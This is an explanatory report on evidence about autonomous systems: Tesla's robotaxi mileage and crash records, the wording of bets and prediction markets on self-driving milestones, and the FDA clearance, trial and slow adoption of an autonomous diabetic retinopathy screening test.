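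Reports on driver assistance are numerous because Tesla's customers drive far more miles than its taxis. Motorhead counts 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in which Tesla had reported one of its systems as engaged, and questioned how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted records. These crashes should not be counted as robotaxi accidents, and engagement alone does not prove that the software caused them.

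### What Tesla's mileage can establish

On Tesla's earnings call of 22 July 2026, the company's AI chief said the unsupervised fleet had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, 2026). Tesla announced 1 million unsupervised miles on 3 September and 10 million "autonomous" miles on 2 December.

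The rule of three gives the most that each total could establish about a type of crash that had never happened.

| Date | Miles announced | Highest rate still plausible after no such crash |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2026 | 380,000 unsupervised | One per 127,000 miles |
| 3 September 2026 | 1 million unsupervised | One per 333,000 miles |
| 2 December 2026 | 10 million "autonomous" | One per 3.3 million miles |

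These totals are useful for studying common crashes but not deadly ones. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A system ten times as deadly would still have about an 89% chance of driving its first million miles without killing anyone. To rule out a death rate above the human average, Tesla would need about 250 million miles without a death. At the pace of 230,400 miles a day that IT之家 reports for early December, that would take nearly three more years.

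Kothari notes that Tesla did not explain whether the 10 million miles included supervised driving or tests before the paid service began. Other reported figures are consistent with a total made up only of unsupervised miles, but they do not prove it. Motorhead puts the driverless fleet at nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, so reaching 10 million would have required an average of roughly 130,000 miles a day over the next two months. The daily pace reported for early December was almost three times that of mid-October, which fits that average if the pace rose from about 80,000 to 230,000 miles a day.

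If they are all unsupervised, about four-fifths of the miles date from October or later, when Tesla was expanding its territory and adding large numbers of Cybercabs. A limit calculated from the total assumes that the newer cars and streets are no riskier than the old.

### The crash record

Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal reports from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The driverless crashes first appear in May 2026. There were three a month through July, nine in August and six in September.

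At least six driverless crashes had therefore happened before Tesla reported "zero notable incidents". The statement can be true only if Tesla considers none of them notable. That may be defensible for a light bump caused by another driver, but a safety claim that depends on the word "notable" needs a definition of it.

Twenty-four crashes in about 2 million miles is 12 per million. With so few crashes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 8 to 18. Waymo's rate in California that summer was 6.0 per million miles, counting any contact. The federal reports leave out the lightest crashes, which should make Tesla's rate look lower, so the comparison suggests that Waymo's cars crashed less often. It isn't conclusive, because the companies drove in different cities and their crashes were reported under different rules.

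Motorhead also says that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than miles, but the published totals for the driverless cars suggest the opposite. If Tesla's mileage grew steadily between its July and September announcements, the fleet had nine crashes in about 470,000 miles by the end of July, or 19 per million. In August and September it had 15 crashes in roughly 1.5 million miles, or 10 per million. The lower rate could be due to chance, but a rising monthly crash count isn't evidence of worsening software when the fleet is driving several times as far.

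Severity labels also need careful reading. One report from Dallas in September 2026 is categorised as "minor with hospitalisation". The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the account, in which the car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour near roadworks and one of its two riders later claimed to have sought medical care.

The Cybercab's early crash record mixes taxi service with testing. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) relays a count of eight crashes in the two months after the launch. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish account of the same crashes, adds that four happened during driverless taxi service, at about 5 miles per hour or less. Both crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed trials with a test driver.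 Those two crashes matter for judging Tesla's testing but do not measure the risk to a paying passenger.

These reports leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In September 2026, a petitioner sent NHTSA three videos and alleged that Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The agency listed no crashes or injuries and had not yet decided whether the allegation was true.

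### A car for sale that its owner cannot drive

On 13 November 2026, Tesla invited "select customers" to buy a Cybercab for personal use for $29,990. *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender, 2026) reports that buyers must pay a non-refundable $1,000 deposit and subscribe to the self-driving software for $299 a month, with the first month included. An owner who stopped subscribing could not move the car, since there is no other way to drive it.

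The sale is a limited release, because it is by invitation and the owner may use the Cybercab only inside the geofence where Tesla's Robotaxi service already runs, starting in Austin. Tesla's executives present it as a trial. Potter, in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, describes the first deliveries as a small pilot to study ownership, and Hogan, in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*, writes that the first customers will more or less be beta testers.

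Deliveries had not begun by 3 December, when Musk told shareholders that Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month and offer them more widely in 2027. Levin, in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*, quotes him as saying that the software was a week or two from completion. Without it, a privately owned Cybercab could get stuck and its owner would have no way to rescue it. A remote operator or a recovery crew can deal with a stranded car in Tesla's own fleet, but it is unclear who would do this for a privately owned one.

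The car's legal status is also unsettled. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. On the day the Cybercab entered service, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's basis for certifying it. The agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says officials will consider how much Tesla relied on a judgment that certain standards do not apply to the car. A standard for brake pedals, for example, is hard to apply to a car that has none. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the agency is rewriting several such standards, but that the existing ones remain in force until it finishes.

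Zoox, whose vehicles also lack conventional controls, petitioned NHTSA and waited for approval, which it won in July 2026, as Stan notes in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026). Tesla avoided the wait by self-certifying, but risked NHTSA later rejecting its reading of the federal safety standards. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions, and Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public version of the reply contained no information. The audit does not establish non-compliance, and the Cybercab remained in service while it continued.

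### Prudent engineering or premature labels

Tesla can make a good case for the way it removed supervision. It started with about a dozen cars and a monitor in each, took the monitors out of a few, and expanded after months of driving. California's permit rules require much the same order. In October, Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of engineering, defended the Cybercab sale in similar terms, saying the company would start small, learn about delivery, ownership and fleet management, and then scale up. Having a remote operator move a stuck car is also a reasonable safeguard while the software still has this problem.

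Critics object mainly to the names Tesla gave each stage. It used the name Robotaxi when every car had an employee aboard, and it calls cars unsupervised even though remote staff sometimes drive them. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, adds that for a decade Tesla has promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars by the end of the next year, and now promises it for the middle of 2027. Dow's claim that a Cybercab buyer couldn't use the car at all was too strong, because the terms published three weeks later allow use inside the Robotaxi areas. His broader complaint still applies to Tesla's other customers, who must keep watching the road.

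The critics are also right that Tesla discloses too little. A gradual approach is prudent only if the results of each stage justify the next, and outsiders cannot check whether they did. As James notes, Tesla has published neither a breakdown of unsupervised miles by city nor detailed safety and disengagement data. A count of remote takeovers, including the uneventful ones, would show how much of the supervisor's job is now done remotely.

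## Bets and predictions on self-driving cars

Tesla's Robotaxi began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 22 June 2025. Eight days later, traders on Polymarket, an exchange for bets on future events, gave Tesla a 2% chance of meeting the terms of a contract on a launch by the end of June, according to *Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week* (Hetzner, 2025). They had put $7.2 million into the contract.

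A Yes share in such a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 2 cents implies a probability of about 2%. The *resolution criteria*, the written conditions that decide whether a forecast or bet came true, define the event. This contract required a driverless taxi service that the general public could use. It excluded any programme "restricted to Tesla employees, invite-only testers, closed-beta participants", and in June only people Tesla had invited could order a car.

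Elon Musk called the contract a "money-making opportunity" less than two weeks before the deadline, when the implied chance of a launch was 14%. Electrek's *Elon Musk said to bet on Tesla delivering Robotaxi in June* reported that one bettor followed the suggestion and lost $50,000. Another lost $28,000 and then staked $27,000 on a launch by the end of July.

### Which term decided the Polymarket contracts

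Electrek cited two features of the June service that might have disqualified it. Riders needed an invitation, and an employee sat in the passenger seat. Polymarket's contracts with the same core wording but later deadlines make it possible to tell which feature mattered.

Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records, shows No shares in the June, July and August contracts selling for 99.9 cents at the end. For the contracts with deadlines of 31 October, 31 December and 30 June 2026, the last trades valued a Yes share at 99.9 cents and took place around September 2025, well before the deadlines. Trading ends when a contract settles, so these three almost certainly settled as Yes that month.

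Tesla opened its Robotaxi app to the public in early September, according to OECD's *Tesla Opens Robotaxi App to Public Amid Safety and Regulatory Concerns* (2025). The monitors stayed in the cars, so public access had decided the outcome rather than the monitor's presence. The rules allowed a person in the car for emergencies as long as that person was not "physically positioned to take control", as a safety driver in the driver's seat would be. A monitor with no steering wheel or pedals could therefore be allowed.

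The bettor who next bought July shares and held them to the end would have lost again, but the same stake on October would have paid out.

### Driverless but not unsupervised

Polymarket ran a separate contract on whether Tesla would release "unsupervised" Full Self-Driving by the end of 2025. A mode did not count if a person, in the car or elsewhere, had to supervise continuously or "remain ready to intervene at any moment". Tesla also had to make the feature broadly accessible, through a public taxi service or in customers' cars.

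On 30 June 2025, traders gave this contract a 59% chance and the other one 2%. The prices did not conflict, because this contract's deadline was six months later. Its odds had already begun to fall. Molla's *After Tesla earnings, prediction markets think unsupervised FSD is less likely* traces the fall to the launch with a monitor in the passenger seat, and reports that the odds were at their lowest yet after a Tesla earnings call later that year. Struct's record ends around January 2026, with No at 99.9 cents.

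So a bet that Tesla would launch a driverless taxi service in 2025 and a bet that it would not release unsupervised driving that year were both right, even though they were about the same cars.

The monitors caused more difficulty on Manifold, where people bet with play money and a question's author normally decides the answer. *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?* required service at SAE level 4 or above, without a safety driver, by the end of June. Its author resolved it No on 3 July, reasoning that the employee in the front seat was a safety driver whichever side they sat on (Manifold, 2025). The author did not decide whether the cars were level 4 or whether the riders were a closed testing group.

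One trader objected that Tesla had announced only a pilot, so a launch with monitors was "as planned". That is a fair reading of Tesla's investor update. But Musk had also promised Teslas "in the wild with no one in them, in June, in Austin" (Stumpf, 2025, *Tesla's Big Robotaxi Promises Fall Flat As 2025 Comes To A Close*). The question did not specify whose statement of the plan counted.

A second Manifold market, created by a trader called dreev, took much longer. *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025) gave Tesla until 31 August. Its terms excluded a backup driver in the driver's seat, but dreev had not foreseen a monitor in the passenger seat and had to work out a rule after the launch. Under that rule, a system is below level 4 if a monitor must watch the road with a finger on a kill switch, even if nobody ever presses it. A car that would hit a child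 who ran into the road needs supervision even if no child ever does. In early 2026 dreev added that a button for slamming on the brakes would count as supervision, while a button for requesting a stop when safe would not.

Outsiders couldn't establish which kind of button Tesla had, so the traders argued from circumstantial evidence. By April 2026 dreev doubted that a monitor in the passenger seat could react fast enough to prevent the worst crashes, which suggested that the monitors might not have been essential to safety. Another trader replied that slowing down is the right response in almost every emergency, and that Tesla moved the monitor into the driver's seat for highway trips, where reaction time matters most. The reply is persuasive, because Tesla would have had little reason to move the monitor for those trips if the monitor were there only to reassure passengers.

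The terms also kept changing. Manifold's *Will Tesla launch level 4 robotaxis this summer?* (2025), a July copy of the same market under its earlier title, shows that dreev added "non-handpicked" to the access rule after learning that Tesla was choosing its riders. In November dreev proposed also requiring driverless miles to grow roughly exponentially over the following year, and in February proposed requiring the cars to be at least as safe as human drivers. Each change was reasonable, but people who had bet in June 2025 had not agreed to any of them. Nor was dreev neutral, since *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis*, in dreev's newsletter AGI Friday, had predicted that no level 4 launch would happen that summer. To their credit, dreev discussed the reasoning in public and looked for evidence that even committed Yes bettors would accept.

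The market was still open on 9 May 2026, more than eight months after the deadline, and Manifold showed a 9% chance of Yes. Under the market's terms, the presumed answer from 22 June 2026 was No unless Tesla became transparent about remote operation and disengagements. Tesla had published no detailed disengagement data by that September, which points to No.

### A bet that no geofenced service can win

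John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, and Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the programmers' site Stack Overflow, have bet $10,000 on self-driving cars, payable to a charity of the winner's choice. Under the terms Atwood sets out in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if, by 1 January 2030, "completely autonomous self-driving cars meeting SAE J3016 level 5" are "commercially available for passenger use in major cities". J3016 is the SAE standard that defines the levels of driving automation.

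The outcome of the bet depends almost entirely on the level 5 requirement. Level 5 rules out any geofence, so Carmack would lose even if Waymo replaced every taxi in Los Angeles. If the bet had specified level 4, he would probably have won already, because Waymo sells rides to the public in Los Angeles and Phoenix, both among the ten largest American cities.

The remaining terms leave several things open:

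- "Major cities" means any of the ten most populous in the United States. One city is probably enough, but the plural could support a demand for more. San Francisco is too small to count.
- "Commercially available" could mean a car for sale or a ride for hire. The terms set no maximum price and no minimum number of cars.
- Atwood explains level 5 as driving "under all conditions" except natural disasters and emergencies. The SAE standard is more lenient, since it excuses a car from conditions that would defeat an ordinary driver. A heavy snowstorm could fall between the two.
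- The journey must require "zero human attention or interaction". This plainly covers the passenger, but it is less clear whether it covers a remote assistant.
- Nobody is named as judge. Since manufacturers assign their own SAE levels, a company could call its car level 5 in December 2029 and leave Carmack and Atwood to decide whether to believe it.

Perhaps none of this matters between friends betting for charity, and a snowstorm is very unlikely to decide the bet. But as a forecast, the bet gives little information about driverless taxis, because Atwood can be right about level 5 even in a year when most Americans can hail a car with no driver.

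### Brooks grades his own predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than". He wrote that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would come to a major American city no earlier than 2032, even if it covered only part of the city. A service with fixed stops would come no earlier than 2021 and would reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities no earlier than 2028.

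*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) keeps the original wording of Brooks's predictions beside his later comments. In January 2025 he granted that Waymo had, eight years early, a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032. He created a category called "hemming and hawing" instead of marking the prediction wrong. The category is for achievements that appear to have arrived but depend on people whose involvement the companies do not disclose.

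Brooks argues in his defence that in 2018 everyone understood a self-driving car to need no further human input after it learned its destination. Remote staff also undermine the business case, because a taxi without a driver was supposed to save the driver's wages. He therefore expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the companies succeed.

Critics answered Brooks in *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion that calvinfo started on the forum Hacker News. A commenter called bhelkey accused Brooks of "rules lawyering", noting that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024. Another commenter replied that remote help does not count as a disengagement, and that the companies were the ones manipulating definitions. bhelkey partly conceded, agreeing that a car needing help every 10 to 20 minutes would not be level 4.

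bhelkey had a better example in Brooks's prediction about robots that can find their way around a cluttered home. Brooks declined to count small four-legged robots, partly because they are unsafe around children, and the original prediction had no such condition. Others in the discussion defended him, arguing that a robot that scrambles over clutter isn't navigating around it.

This dispute is more serious than it looks because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early, so every condition the forecaster adds afterwards makes failure less likely. The critics are mostly right about remote help. The 2018 entry specified a "driverless" service without mentioning remote staff, and the SAE standard permits remote assistance at level 4. Brooks also repeats a belief that the cars need help every few miles, but Waymo's California filing for the summer of 2026 works out to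 about one assisted stop per 200 miles.

Brooks has a stronger argument that he uses less, based on the wording of his 2018 prediction. It specified *arbitrary* pick-up and drop-off points, and after two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 he complained that the car chooses where to collect him and rarely stops at his house. This objection supports a verdict that the prediction was nearly met about eight years early, which means his forecast of 2032 was still wrong.

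Brooks sometimes grades his own predictions more harshly than their wording requires. In 2018 he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was heading for less than 8%, so the prediction is safe as worded, but Brooks says he was far too optimistic. He never edits the original entries, so readers can judge the predictions for themselves.

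Brooks's newer judgements are harder to check. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without driver controls. Eight months later, Condon (2026) reported in *A Storm of Cybercabs* that Tesla had put such taxis on the streets of Austin. Brooks was wrong if any paid service counts as deployment, but he could argue that a few hundred cars in one city are not a "realistic" one.

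### One service under three sets of terms

The table applies three of these criteria to Tesla's Austin service on three dates, ignoring the original deadlines.

| | 30 June 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | Invited | Public app | Public app |
| Employee in the car | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Polymarket, "driverless" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Polymarket, "unsupervised" | No | No | Probably yes |
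| Carmack and Atwood | No | No | No |

The "probably" is there because Tesla's remote operators sometimes drive the cars. The unsupervised contract allowed remote oversight only for emergencies, not continuous supervision, and Tesla does not disclose how closely its staff watch the cars.

The September 2025 column is also open to dispute. The contract excluded invited testers, and Brooks wrote that Tesla was still vetting its paying customers that December. If he was right, a strict judge could have withheld the Yes on "driverless" for several more months.

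A date in late January 2026 would be harder still. Only a few cars were running without safety monitors, though Bloomberg's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) described this as the start of "actual robotaxi rides". By then, Polymarket's traders had treated the driverless service as launched for four months. Those few cars might have met the unsupervised contract's requirement on supervision, but it is unclear whether a service with so few of them was "broadly accessible". dreev wrote on Manifold the next day that the rides did not yet "count as real".

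A minimum number of rides would have helped. Another Manifold market required a service to give 10,000 rides in 2025 with no human available as a backup, and to still be running at the end of the year. It resolved No on 19 January 2026. Tesla probably passed 10,000 rides by July 2026, when it reported 380,000 unsupervised miles. If the average ride was 10 miles and the cars drove as many miles empty as with passengers, that would be 19,000 rides. But "no human available as a backup", read literally, would also disqualify Waymo, because its cars can call for help.

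### What a forecast question should specify

Most of these disputes came from one of six gaps. The right-hand column gives example wording, and a question about trucks or private cars would need different numbers.

| Element | Wording that left a gap | Firmer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Closed testing group" | Any adult can install the app and order a ride within a week, without an invitation |
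| Place | "Major cities" | Trips between any two addresses in a named area of at least 100 square miles |
| Supervision | "Safety driver" | No employee in the car or following it, and nobody watching continuously from elsewhere; advice to a car that asks for it is allowed |
| Volume | "Broadly accessible" | At least 10,000 paid rides a month |
| Duration | "Launches" | In three consecutive months |
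| Judge | "Consensus of credible reporting" | A named data source, a named person to interpret it, and a default answer if the data do not appear |

The terms on supervision need the most care because companies can move the supervisor. If the terms rule out a supervisor only in the driver's seat, a company can put one in the passenger seat, or in a following vehicle if they rule out only the car. It is safer to describe what the supervisor does, as dreev eventually did, and then list the known positions as examples.

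Even carefully worded bets need someone to judge the outcome. Late in 2025, traders had more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch an American platform that year. The company had quietly opened the platform to a small group of testers, and Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that traders could not agree whether this made it "live". Polymarket settles such disputes by a vote among holders of a crypto token called UMA. The disagreement was about access, which had also decided the Tesla contracts in June.

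One of the two Manifold market creators ruled within three days on the evidence available, and some traders felt cheated. The other waited for the facts to emerge and was still waiting the following May. Setting a fixed date for the ruling, with a default answer, avoids both problems. But if missing data means No, the question partly becomes a forecast of whether the company will publish anything. There was a real possibility that Tesla would publish nothing in 2026, so a forecaster who gave a low probability might have been doubting the company's openness rather than its cars.

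## An autonomous eye-screening test, cleared in 2018

On 11 April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed IDx, a company in Iowa, to sell IDx-DR, software that diagnoses an eye disease without a clinician reading the image. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine to receive such permission. Robotaxi companies and their critics argue about whether a person is still supervising the car, but the FDA's decision settled the equivalent question for this test. The company is now called Digital Diagnostics and the test LumineticsCore. Insurance records suggest that five years after the decision, very few Americans with diabetes had taken a test of this kind.

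### What the software decides alone

*Diabetic retinopathy* is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels leak or close up, often before the patient notices anything. Treatment works best early, so medical societies recommend a yearly eye examination. Fewer than half of American patients follow this advice, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which reports the trial behind the FDA's decision. IDx wanted to move the examination into the clinics where people already go for their diabetes.

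Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. A computer sends them to the company's server, where one algorithm checks within seconds whether they are good enough. In the trial, if three attempts failed, the operator widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried up to three more times. A second algorithm then looks for signs of the disease, such as bleeding and tiny bulges in the vessels, and combines them into a single result. *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), a news item from the American College of Physicians, gives the two possible results: the software has found more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or it has not and the patient should come back in 12 months.

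The software therefore decides alone whether the photographs are usable and whether the disease has passed the mild stage. Nobody approves the reading before it takes effect, so this is not supervised deployment. The manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, an article from March 2026, calls this arrangement exceptional. Staff still take the photographs, a physician reviews the result and advises the patient, and a specialist decides on treatment.

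The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, also limits the test to one model of camera and to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. These limits work much like a driverless car's operational design domain. The summary warns that the software does not look for any other disease. In the trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. The software flagged five of them, but only for retinopathy. An eye specialist might have noticed the enlarged cup in the other six.

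### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and a company normally needs its permission before selling all but the simplest kinds of new device. The three main routes to permission have different standards of evidence, which the agency sets out in *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, *De Novo Classification Request* and *Premarket Approval (PMA)*.

| Route | When a company uses it | What the company must show |
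|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A comparable device, the *predicate*, is already legally on the market | The new device is as safe and effective as the predicate; the evidence may be laboratory tests, clinical data or both |
| De Novo | No predicate exists, and the risk is low or moderate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and probable benefits that outweigh probable risks; clinical data where relevant |
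| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk, for example because it sustains life | Enough valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective, normally including clinical investigations |

Strictly speaking, the FDA "clears" a device by the first route, "grants" a request by the second and "approves" a device only by the third. News reports often call all three approval, as the ACP headline did. *Clearance* here means permission by any of the three routes.

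IDx took the De Novo route because nothing like its product was on sale. It filed on 12 January 2018, and the FDA expedited the review after designating the test a "Breakthrough Device", as the University of Iowa (2018) announced that February. The FDA decided 89 days after the filing, compared with its usual goal of 150 review days for De Novo requests.

A De Novo grant also creates a new type of device, which competitors can use as a predicate. AEYE Health did so with a rival test, AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared on 10 November 2022 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification* database). AEYE Health still had to test on patients under the 510(k) route, because the FDA had attached conditions to the new device type. Every maker must measure how often the software is right under the expected conditions of use, test how much results vary between operators and cameras, and provide a training programme.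 *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of AEYE-DS in over 1,200 patients.

Patients can encounter a device long before it is cleared. The legal threshold is *commercial distribution*, which federal regulations define in eCFR's *§ 807.3 Definitions* as distribution of a device held or offered for sale. The definition excludes devices in approved investigational use, meaning studies on patients under an exemption from the normal rules. During such a study, the company may not promote or test-market the device. It may charge only enough to recover its costs, according to CustomsMobile's *Prohibition of promotion and other practices*. California's rule for driverless test cars is stricter because it bans fares.

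The FDA is stricter than California about software updates. IDx had to give the agency a protocol specifying how large a software change would require a new 510(k) application.

Clearance permits a company to market a device for its stated use. None of the three routes requires evidence that any clinic wants to buy the device.

### What the trial measured

Between January and July 2017, IDx's trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. At the same visit, a professional photographer used a different camera to take wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of the retina. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the images without seeing the software's result, and their majority verdict was the standard for judging the software.

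IDx paid for the trial, and the paper lists the company among its authors' affiliations. As a safeguard, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial and denied IDx access to the software and the results until the data were final.

The researchers could compare the two verdicts for 819 participants.

| | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended referral | 173 | 65 |
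| Software gave a negative result | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. After statistical adjustments, the paper's headline figures are 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The specificity figure is corrected because, partway through the study, the researchers decided to recruit more people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases of disease.

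Abràmoff and colleagues write that the results exceeded targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The estimates did, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. The formal hypothesis test used a lower sensitivity threshold of 75%, which the software clearly passed. The photographs showed sight-threatening disease in only one of the 25 people it missed. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients directly found 33% to 73% of cases, measured against the same grading standard.

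The software produced a result for 96.1% (819 of 852) of the participants whom the experts could grade. About two-thirds of participants needed only one set of photographs, and nearly a quarter needed eye drops. Of the 33 people for whom the software gave no result, ten had more than mild disease. The label tells clinics to retest patients without a result or send them to a specialist, so the test's performance depends partly on what the staff do. If the ten count as missed, sensitivity falls to 173 of 208, or 83%. If every clinic followed the label, 183 of the 208 would reach a specialist, or 88%.

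An almost identical version of the software had found 97% of cases in a laboratory study on stored images. The trial figure was ten percentage points lower, partly because the comparison was stricter. In the laboratory study, experts judged the same photographs as the software, but in the trial they had better ones, which showed more of the retina and revealed swelling that flat images can hide. The rest of the drop was probably due to novice photographers and less selected patients, which a clinic would also have.

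How far a patient should trust a referral depends on how common the disease is. In the trial, where 24% of participants had it, 73% of referrals were correct. In a clinic where 10% of patients had it, the trial's headline figures imply that the share would be

(0.10 × 0.872) / (0.10 × 0.872 + 0.90 × 0.093) ≈ 0.51,

or about half. The unnecessary referrals cost time and money, but a specialist would examine those patients before treating anyone.

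The software was also consistent. In a separate study for the FDA, operators tested 24 people ten times each, using two cameras. For 23 of them, the software gave the same result every time it produced one, although consistent results can still be wrong.

### Billing codes and insurance claims

American clinics bill insurers using standard procedure codes. The code for autonomous retinopathy screening, 92229, took effect on 1 January 2021, almost three years after IDx-DR's clearance. It covers the procedure rather than one product, so claims filed under it can include competitors' tests.

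Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for codes specific to medical AI. They found 15,097 claims for retinopathy screening. Only one of the other 15 AI procedures they identified, an analysis of heart scans, had passed 10,000, although the FDA had by then cleared more than 500 AI devices. (They date IDx-DR's clearance to 12 January 2018, which was the day IDx filed its request.)

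The database held roughly 40% of American claims. If the rest followed the same pattern, clinics billed for about 38,000 tests in 29 months. Over 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (2023), and about a third of people with diabetes have retinopathy. The other 20 million or so should have had an examination each year, or about 48 million examinations over the period. The AI tests would be fewer than one in a thousand of these, and less than 1% even if the true number were ten times higher.

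A large error is possible, because claims miss several kinds of use:

- The database consists mainly of commercial insurance for people under 65, but diabetes is most common among older people, whom Medicare, the public insurance programme, usually covers.
- A clinic that ran the test in an unpaid pilot, or never billed for it, left no claim.
- The code did not exist before 2021, so a search for it cannot find earlier tests.

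Claims also don't show whether patients referred by the software ever saw a specialist, and the test can only save their sight if they do.

Payment helps explain the slow start. Wu and colleagues give Medicare's 2021 rate as $45.36. Anthem, a large private insurer, had negotiated a median rate of $127.81 in California and New York in late 2022. Medicare's formula assigns no value to a physician's work on this test, so the fee has to cover the equipment and staff. Wu and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argued that a clinic could lose money on every patient it screened. Use of medical AI was also concentrated in areas with academic hospitals. Of the postal areas with an academic hospital, 71% had at least one claim for some AI procedure, compared with 9% of the others.

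The camera may have been another obstacle. In 2023 Digital Diagnostics tested a successor, LumineticsGo, at eight primary care practices. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the LumineticsGo camera as handheld and cheaper, and the new system needs only one photograph of each eye.

Monthly claims were growing exponentially when Wu and colleagues' data ended, so low use in 2023 doesn't mean use is still low. More recently, *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but that doesn't show how often they use it. One test a week at each of 1,000 clinics would total about 52,000 a year, while ten every working day would total about 2.5 million, a substantial share of the people who need screening.

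Counts of billing codes have the same weakness. Serif Health's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* tracks 21 groups of AI procedures under 48 codes as of March 2026, up from the 16 groups and 32 codes in Wu and colleagues' study. The company, which sells price data, cautions that clinics cannot bill separately for much of the AI they use. New codes make more AI use visible, but they don't show that doctors use AI more often.

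### Google's system in Thai clinics

By contrast, Google worked with Thailand's health ministry to put its own retinopathy software into 11 clinics in two provinces, and visited regularly over eight months to study how nurses used it, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. This was a pilot, because it covered so few clinics and its purpose was to learn from them, although the resulting paper, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), calls the system deployed.

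The clinics had good reason to want Google's software, because it could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the images to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*, which quotes an MIT Technology Review article, notes that the system had a European CE mark, which covered Thailand, but was still waiting for FDA approval. It was therefore screening patients without the FDA permission that IDx-DR already had.

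It had also passed a large test. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, but left out photographs too poor to read.

In the clinics, the software rejected many photographs. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* lists poor lighting as a cause, along with slow internet connections that delayed screening or forced patients to rebook. Nurses were frustrated, and the researchers heard concerns about the time, cost and travel patients might face. Rejecting a blurred image is a sensible precaution because a guess could miss serious disease, but it can also send a patient on a long journey when a person might have been able to read the picture. Beede and colleagues describe a tension between the image quality the model required and what an under-resourced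 clinic could supply.

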